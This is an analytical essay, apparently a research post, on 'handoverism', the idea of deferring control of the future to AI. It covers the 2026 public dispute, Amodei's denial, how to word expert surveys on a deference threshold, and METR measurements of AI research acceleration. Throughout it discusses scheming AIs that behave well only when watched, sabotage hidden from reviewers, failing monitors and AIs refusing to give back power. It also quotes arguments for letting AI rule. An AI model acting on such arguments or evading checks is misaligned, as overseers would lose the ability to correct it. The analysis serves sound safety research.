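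The case for handing control to AI also depends on very large estimates of how much value human control would lose. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if humans keep control, nobody will steer the future by any moral view, and guesses that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. The compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one. On these guesses, human control would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore wary even of short-term efforts to prevent a handoff, because they might make it less likely ever to happen. Someone who doesn't share these guesses has much less reason to worry about delaying a handoff.

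Many people's first objection is that a handoff would take away their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to elected representatives, and that a good handoff might mean giving AIs political rights. AIs would eventually become so numerous that they made nearly every decision. In that scenario, humans could keep control of the resources near Earth. The comparison with elections is weak, however, because voters can remove a bad representative, while after full deference people could remove the AIs only if the AIs agreed.

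Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI, has gone further in one of several versions of handover that he describes. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he wrote, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo (2026) quotes this passage in *Handing over humanity* and asks how anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned. Her question is equally hard to answer for the first of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions, because evidence that an AI behaves well when it could misbehave is hard to get if the AI can tell when someone is watching.

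Neither writer is trying to locate the necessity threshold. If asked at what level humans should defer, they will give a sufficiency threshold, possibly a very high one. Averaging it with the answers of people who think developers will have no choice but to defer would be a mistake.

### How handoverism became a public dispute

The dispute began on October 22, 2026, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, said in a lecture at Harvard that the AI industry had quietly accepted a future in which machines replace humans as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that he despised this consensus and rejected the sense of inevitability.

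Ball argued that believers in this consensus overestimate how fast AI will push people aside. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about the economy as a whole, but it's less reassuring about AI companies, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Ball conceded that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AIs began to beat those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. Schulman had warned about that development three years earlier.

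On November 11, the writer Ruxandra Teslo published an essay on what she had heard in her first three weeks in San Francisco. Teslo described handoverism as the view that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. She reported that an employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. He thought that nobody could now prevent superintelligence, that there would be no other option once it existed, and that AI rule was better than everyone dying.

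His view is a prediction and a judgement about the alternatives, not an endorsement. Teslo still counts it as handoverism, along with Alexander's willingness to let an aligned AI choose. She distinguishes both from the smaller group who would welcome human extinction if something better replaced us. She also calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover, although that plan begins with governments delaying superintelligence for about ten years. Her definition of handoverists therefore includes people who would rather pause. This affects how to interpret her estimate, which Williams (2026) gives as 30–40% of the AI safety community in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*.

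The word spread quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought it to a much larger audience on November 16, days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Parekh's alternative to one or two AIs running things is billions of AIs working for eight billion people. Two days after Gurley's post, OpenAI published Ball's lecture as an essay. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, says the views are his and not necessarily the company's. But OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* (unrelated to the AI Futures Project) includes a similar principle, that human institutions "should retain primacy in the direction of world affairs".

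Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and later joined Anthropic, denied and disavowed the silent consensus. This is consistent with Leike's earlier work. The Superalignment team wanted AIs to do alignment research, and a person can want that and still want humans to run the world. A denial of handoverism is therefore weak evidence about whether someone expects to defer to AIs on safety research.

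An OpenAI employee who writes as roon was more doubtful that anyone could resist a handoff. He wrote that it's easy to oppose one in principle, but that organizations that embraced AI have done best for decades and, whatever their original goal, end up giving more and more of themselves to it. This is the argument from competition applied to institutions in general. It is a reason to expect that people will defer, but not that they will be glad they did.

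### What Amodei denied

On November 25 the news site Axios tied the idea to Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on two kinds of evidence. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also collected remarks that Amodei had made in public:

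- In February 2026 he said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones that "we really want to turn" over to AI.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first.
- In 2024 he suggested that AIs would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.
- Also in 2024, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

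The first three remarks are about AIs doing particular kinds of work. The fourth comes closer to AIs governing, but Amodei offered it as one possibility and said the AIs' choices could derive from human values. Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases humans will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. So his own words don't show that he wants AIs to rule. The claim about his employees comes from unnamed sources and covers only some of the staff.

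Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AIs. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He argues that a dictator might also decide faster than a parliament, and people rightly don't accept this as a reason for dictatorship. This argument directly answers Bentham's Bulldog's position, since it would hold even if AIs made better decisions.

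He then distinguished AIs that govern from AIs that carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said the second kind of automation could save lives but might need to slow down where it threatened severe job losses.

Building the next AI model is hard to place on either side of this line. It is a task, and largely a matter of writing software, but an AI that does it without effective checks could end up choosing who or what has power afterwards. Amodei treats it as a special case. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he said this process may need limits and repeated Anthropic's position from early November that it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model autonomously without substantial human supervision and understanding.

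This statement is the part of his reply most relevant to the necessity threshold. It rules out full deference under present conditions, but it doesn't settle what Anthropic would do if supervision became too slow and a rival had stopped supervising, which is when Redwood thinks deference becomes the best option left. Meanwhile, Anthropic relies on Claude more and more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's codebase at over 90% in September, up from the 80% that Anthropic reported for May.

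The rivals who criticized the idea hold similar positions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei also called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they too were releasing models that automate more and more work. His criticism has some merit, because all three men publicly reject the same decision handoff while their companies keep building the systems that would make a trust handoff possible.

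Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had gone through full approval. Williams did not believe the denial. He thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and said that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, and Axios stood by its report.

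A third critic, CA23 (2026), tried to infer Anthropic's plan from its actions rather than from Amodei's statements. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. It would then spend its lead on alignment research, and finally let AI improve rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step meant to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not stated any such strategy. If CA23 is right, the company intends to defer to AI at some point, whatever its chief executive thinks of AI government. CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the alignment research.

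The public statements are weak evidence of what these people privately expect. Mills reports that some AI leaders are frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they fear it is feeding a backlash against the technology. An executive with that fear would have good reason to deny expecting to defer to AI, whether or not the denial was true.

In a paper on handoff at frontier AI companies, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, warned of the risks and called on government to get a much better view of what is going on, Mowshowitz reports. Companies would report how much of the relevant work they had already automated, such as the cycle in which AI helps to produce better AI. A company can drift into deference without anyone deciding on it, and rising automation figures would give people outside the company a reason to ask who was still checking the work. The reports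 wouldn't establish whether deferring was necessary or wise.

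## How to ask experts about the threshold

The public argument over handoverism kept returning to the same points, partly because people used the word for several views. Asking experts when deference to AI "becomes necessary" risks causing the same confusion. To get comparable answers, the person asking has to specify far more than seems natural.

### When people can't tell whether they disagree

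For example, when the proposer of the term "trust handoff" published a draft definition, one critic called it slippery. The critic argued that if one person says humans should never hand off trust and another says they inevitably will, it is hard to tell whether the two disagree. The second person can defend an almost trivial claim, that the AIs in an automated economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated, and then go back to predicting a very risky handoff without noticing that the claim has changed.

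The critic compared AIs to a company's employees, who could destroy the company if they all decided to. Boards and shareholders spend little time overseeing employees, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust, because most incentives in society work against destroying the company. The critic would rather ask how much oversight and how many checks and balances there are, and whether one AI or several competing ones hold power. Also, no one can show that a prediction of trust handoff is wrong until someone defines the threshold.

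The proposer liked the comparison, admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with the term because of it, and asked for alternatives. The proposer agreed that it would be nice if the concept were easier to measure, but not that it is unfalsifiable. Both views can be right, because experts will give mixed answers even about a concept that is measurable in principle until the people asking choose a measure.

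An example of what the critic feared came up in the same discussion. The proposer had written in the draft that, to a first approximation, people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Another researcher objected that handing off to AIs that might well be scheming could still be better than the alternatives. The proposer, who had already allowed for that case, replied that the two of them hardly disagreed. The proposer had described something like the sufficiency threshold, and the other researcher something like the indifference point.

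### How much the wording matters

The best-documented wording effect comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which goes to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked in two ways when AI would be able to do all human work. Some respondents read about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others read about "full automation of labor", defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions instructed respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption.

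A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation of labor shouldn't come later. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. These are the years when the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the median respondent's dates. At the 10% level, the gap was only ten years, from 2027 to 2037. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also had a gap of more than 60 years at the 50% level.

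Nobody knows the cause, but Grace and colleagues list some possible explanations. Only people who got the version about tasks were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the version about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that might be among the last to be automated, which could have brought obstacles to mind. Trial interviews suggested that people may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or ignored the instruction about feasibility.

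The answer format also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named a year for each of three probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. For those who gave a probability for each of three years, the figure was 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

The dates experts gave are now outdated. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, from late 2025, still listed the results as coming soon. The effect of wording is more lasting, and asking experts about deference could easily produce it again. "AIs can do every task in safety research" and "AIs can replace safety researchers" sound alike, but experts may give them very different dates.

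AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each one means, which is an easy way to catch misreadings. But it also keeps the wording almost identical between rounds to measure change, so questions that people misread tend to stay in. The first survey on the deference threshold is the best time to get the wording right, because it has no earlier rounds to match.

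### What a question has to fix

A threshold question needs a goal, a task, constraints, a measure of capability, a level of acceptable risk, and some way to judge the answers later. If the question leaves any of these open, respondents will fill it in for themselves.

The goal is hard to state in words that experts will all read the same way. In February 2026, a survey asked people who work on existential risk for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" in incompatible ways. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, kept a major influence. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of our values, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. A third thought permanent disempowerment quite likely but not necessarily bad.

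This ambiguity would make answers to a question about deference hard to interpret, because full deference is arguably itself a kind of disempowerment. A respondent who thinks so has to put the risk of disempowerment from deferring near 100%, however well the AIs behave, while one who doesn't might put it at 5%. The question should be about an outcome that isn't already part of the definition of deference, such as AIs refusing to give power back.

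The question also needs to define deference. A president could make every decision personally but base each one on an AI's briefings, and experts will differ on whether this is deference. One workable test is whether qualified people could find a serious flaw in the AI's work, and act on it, without relying on the word of an equally capable AI. The same test applies to AI monitors like those in Barak's proposal. They count as part of a human check if people could tell when the monitors had failed. Otherwise, people are deferring to the monitors.

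Constraints often go unstated, although they can change the answer completely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of stating one. It forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. Without that condition, a forecaster who expected governments to step in might give the same late date as one who expected the technology to stall. A question about deference needs to state at least the developer's lead time and whether a pause is possible.

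The February survey had a similar gap. It asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, without saying whether the total was fixed. One critic suspects that some respondents voted for more of everything while others made trade-offs between problems.

A survey about deference should also leave physical jobs out of its measure of capability, because safety research needs few robots. The February survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which includes a lot of physical work. Several respondents said that this made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that covers only non-physical work,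 compares the AI with a 90th-percentile professional, and caps its running cost at five times the cost of human labor.

An alternative is to define a level by what a company would prefer. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say an "Automated Coder" exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AIs than have the world's best human researchers but no AIs. Experts can picture both levels without knowing any benchmark. But no company is likely to test these preferences by experiment, and an AI could reach either level while being a poor judge of arguments about alignment.

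Benchmarks have the opposite problem, since anyone can look up the score but people disagree about what it implies. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo recently cut his estimate of the 80%-success horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. If he had stated a deference threshold as a time horizon, it might have moved by a factor of three even though his view of what the AI had to be able to do hadn't changed.

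Scores also change while a survey is running. The Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on April 20, 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed on May 11, the evaluator METR published a result of just over three hours, so the best score was different for early and late respondents. It is safer to describe each level by what the AI can do and ask separately which measurements would show that an AI had reached it.

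How much risk is acceptable is a matter of values, and a survey can separate that question from how large the risk is. Two experts may agree that keeping people in charge carries a 10% risk, but if one would accept 20% and the other only 1%, only the second will call deference necessary. If the survey asks experts to estimate the risks, readers can apply their own limit.

Even then, the format of the question can change the answers. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". It knows of only one such result and doubts that it undermines the survey of AI researchers, partly because researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Still, every expert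 should get the same answer format and the same examples.

### Judging the answers later

Nobody will ever observe the necessity threshold directly, because a developer that defers can't also find out what would have happened if it had kept people in charge. Surveys about vague future events sometimes get around this kind of problem by asking experts to predict a later vote of experts. That makes it possible to score the forecasts, but it can also lead experts to predict their colleagues' opinions instead of judging where the threshold is.

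The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the chance of rapid progress itself. titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, shows why these aren't the same. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. She should then give the panel choosing "rapid" a probability of

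0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

The share of panelists who will choose it is another quantity. On similar assumptions, titotal calculates that her best answer would be 35% under the institute's scoring rule and 20% under another common rule. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate, and at least one experienced forecaster admitted to misreading it. The 23% could therefore combine answers to three different questions.

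The institute corrected the report and said the error had little effect on its main findings. It defended asking about the panel's vote, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable but would ask for the expert's own view separately. This seems right for deference too, since the reason to ask experts is to learn their own views.

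*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest scenario offered in the same question was extremely aggressive. That scenario had household robots making coffee in some homes by the end of 2030, so panelists who expected slower progress had no suitable option. When experts are asked at what capability level deference becomes necessary, the options should therefore start with AIs that already exist.

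### A bad question, rewritten

Almost every part of the question *At what level of AI capability will humans have to defer to AI?* is ambiguous.

- "Level of AI capability" could refer to coding, to research, or to judgement about strategy.
- "Will" could ask for a forecast of what developers are going to do or for advice on what they should do. Either way, it assumes that the level exists and that somebody will reach it.
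- "Humans" could mean one company, which has rivals, or everyone.
- "Have to" leaves out the goal, the alternatives and the acceptable risk.
- "Defer" could mean taking advice, no longer checking the work, or giving up the ability to switch the AI off.

A better version first gives every respondent the same situation:

> A developer has the most capable AIs in the world. A rival is 12 months behind and will not stop improving its AIs, and no government will make it stop. The developer can stop improving its own AIs at any time. It wants to get through the next ten years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe occurs if anyone's AIs kill at least a tenth of humanity, or if they take power or refuse to give it back against the wishes of the people they are supposed to serve. The work is making the next generation of AIs safe and deciding when to build it. People are "checking" this work if they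 could find a serious flaw in it and act in time. They may use AI tools, as long as they could tell if the tools had failed.

It then lists four levels of capability:

- **A:** the best AIs available on the day of the survey, listed by name
- **B:** Automated Coder, as defined above
- **C:** Superhuman AI Researcher, as defined above
- **D:** AIs that outperform top human experts at all non-physical work, including judging research and strategy

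The single question becomes five items:

1. *Screening.* In this situation, is there any level of capability, on the list or above it, at which even the best strategy that keeps people checking would carry more than a 5% risk of catastrophe? Choose one: yes; no, people could keep the risk to 5% or less at any level; the risk is above 5% already, whatever the developer does; the situation is too unrealistic to answer.
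2. *Necessity.* At each level, how likely is a catastrophe if the developer follows the best strategy that keeps people checking?
3. *Sufficiency.* Suppose that the AIs are not scheming. What is the lowest level, if any, at which they would do the work at least as well as a strong team of human safety researchers with plenty of time? How likely is it that the developer's AIs at that level really would not be scheming?
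4. *Indifference.* At each level, how likely is a catastrophe if the developer hands the work to the AIs it would actually have, and people stop checking it?
5. *Later check.* Suppose that before the end of 2028 an outside evaluator hides 100 acts of sabotage in the research logs of a company whose AIs have reached level B. How many will the company's reviewers find with their usual tools?

The screening item lets people say that no threshold exists. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had no such item for its milestones, and when someone answered "never" to a question about dates, Grace and colleagues recorded it as 100 million years. This didn't affect their analysis, but it treated a disagreement with the question as a prediction of a very late date.

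The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey handled this better. It first asked for the probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then asked when they would agree, assuming they did. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would think there was a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050, not 50%, so quoting the year alone is misleading.

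The screening item also separates people who might all have answered "never" to the original question. Mowshowitz could choose "yes", while someone who trusts human supervision of any AI would choose the first "no". The option for risk that is already above 5% is for pessimists who think the rival alone creates that much risk. A 5% limit is useless for them, so whoever analyzes the results should try a higher one. Everyone who accepts the situation then answers the other items, so even people who choose "no" provide numbers.

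Suppose that one respondent gives these answers to items 2 and 4 (the numbers are invented):

| Level | Risk if people keep checking | Risk if people stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 60% |
| B | 4% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 30% |
| D | 45% | 25% |

With a 5% limit, her necessity threshold lies between B and C. But at C, handing the work over would be even riskier than keeping it, so she would still want people to check. Her indifference point lies between C and D. If she answered D to item 3, she thinks AIs at that level would be good enough if they weren't scheming, and much of the remaining 25% probably reflects her doubt that they would be honest. She might have answered the original question with C or D, and nobody could have told which of these things she meant.

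Items 2 and 4 are worth asking again about a developer that has five years and whose rivals have verifiably stopped. If the expert's risk estimate at level C falls from 20% to 4%, deference at that level was necessary because of the rivals, and her disagreement with someone who says "never" may be more about politics than about AI. Because the answer format doubled a forecast in the 2023 survey, it would also make sense to ask half the respondents for the levels at which the risk passes 5%, 20% and 50%, instead of the risk at each level.

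Only answers to item 5 can be scored, and only if somebody runs the test. The result would bear on the premise that human checks fail against sabotage, which is one part of the case that deferring to AI is necessary. If the reviewers find 90 of the 100 planted cases, an expert who predicted 30 was too pessimistic about checks on that kind of sabotage. The expert could still be right that a capable schemer would hide its work better than the evaluator did, or that the checks take longer than the developer's lead time allows.

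## Measurements that could show the threshold is near

If experts agreed on a capability level at which humans must defer to AI, someone would still have to detect when AIs reached it. No single measurement is enough, because the necessity threshold also depends on a developer's lead time and on how well people can check the AIs' work. But several measurements give evidence about part of it, and AI companies already use some of them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

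### Time horizons

METR measures time horizons with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs each AI on the same ones and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If a task takes people t hours and the AI's time horizon is h, the AI's chance of completing it is roughly

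1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the AI reaches an 80% chance only on tasks a quarter as long, so anyone who ties a threshold to a time horizon has to give the success rate too.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If this pace held, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. It would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

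An AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in 27 hours, because METR times people who, like freelancers, are new to the project. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and software can score most of them. AIs do worse on messier work. The horizon also doesn't show which tasks an AI can do reliably. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

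The human completion times are a weak point. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Better data is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same with 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours, and the models might have advanced before the work was finished.

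ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. One plausible kind of systematic error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62. A threshold has to be set at a particular horizon, which METR measures less reliably than the growth rate.

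The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

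The gap between benchmarks and real work may be larger than any of these errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since the benchmark horizons are not METR's own measurements. Still, an expert who proposes deferring at a one-month horizon has to specify whether this means a month of test tasks or a month of a company's actual research.

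METR is also running out of tests that models fail. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Tests like this can still show that a model has some ability, but they can no longer show that it lacks a dangerous one, and people who want a warning before the necessity threshold need that evidence.

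### Judgement and research taste

Redwood Research's standard for an AI worth deferring to includes good judgement in areas where feedback is poor. There is less evidence on this than on coding, and so far it is less favorable to the models. METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of safety research, which requires working out what to test and whether an argument holds.

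The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many combined benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore perform quite differently on real work.

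The kinds of mistakes matter more than the averages. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. If AIs doing safety research had that last fault, they would approve their own weak results, and AIs checking them might approve them too. Redwood's hope that each generation of AIs will make the next more trustworthy depends on AIs recognizing when their own work is worse.

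Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, so the results don't show that the models are useless for such work. Epoch studies trends in AI, so its tasks are only a rough stand-in for alignment research. The test also measures only whether models are good enough to defer to, not whether deferring is necessary, since a developer short of time might have to defer to models that fail it.

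### How much of the research AI does

Companies also publish figures on how far AI has taken over their own research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It released the figure with three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

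People supervise the tasks that Claude leads, so even if Claude led 100% of the work, people could be checking everything or nothing that matters. Showing whether the company was deferring would also require measuring the share of Claude-led work in which people could have caught a serious flaw.

The share is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. If research at Anthropic has sped up by more than that, Claude must also be speeding up the work that people lead.

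The volume of code supports the same conclusion. Kwa (2026) calculated what an eightfold rise in merged code implies for a researcher's total output. If a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone more than double that output in every standard economic model he tried. Anthropic concedes that this assumption is generous, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling.

### How much faster the research goes

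METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.
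- On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the factor is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR includes models from all developers, the factor is 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone surveying experts about deference should ask who has seen the unredacted version, since otherwise a difference in access could look like a difference in judgement.

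A doubling of progress probably requires a much larger gain for individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how large in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Model capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. They must then improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (Those figures fit if algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of the progress.) To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
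2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labor increases, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the gain in labor has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

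Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The match is weak support because her estimate is, as she says, very uncertain, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

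An experiment can avoid relying on such impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This result compares two models on a single, easily scored task, so it can't confirm or refute the 12-fold figure, which compares internal models with no AI.

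These figures help show whether deferring to AI is necessary mainly because they indicate how much time developers have. If progress doubles in speed, a developer has half as long between one capability level and the next to build monitors and train its reviewers. A rival six months behind can also cover in those months what used to take a year. But Anthropic reached its doubling while people supervised the work, which is evidence that supervision does not yet hold progress below that pace. To argue that developers must stop checking, one would also need to know how much human checks slow progress, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

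The doubling also bears on the claim that a rival could soon race ahead to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then speed up on its own. He thinks a doubling from extra labor rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that the shortage could still slow research later.

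Experts underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of when AIs that people should defer to will exist, though it doesn't discredit Greenblatt's view of which AIs those are.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for AI research. Experts could use one as a ready-made definition, but the companies wrote them to trigger more caution, not deference to AI.

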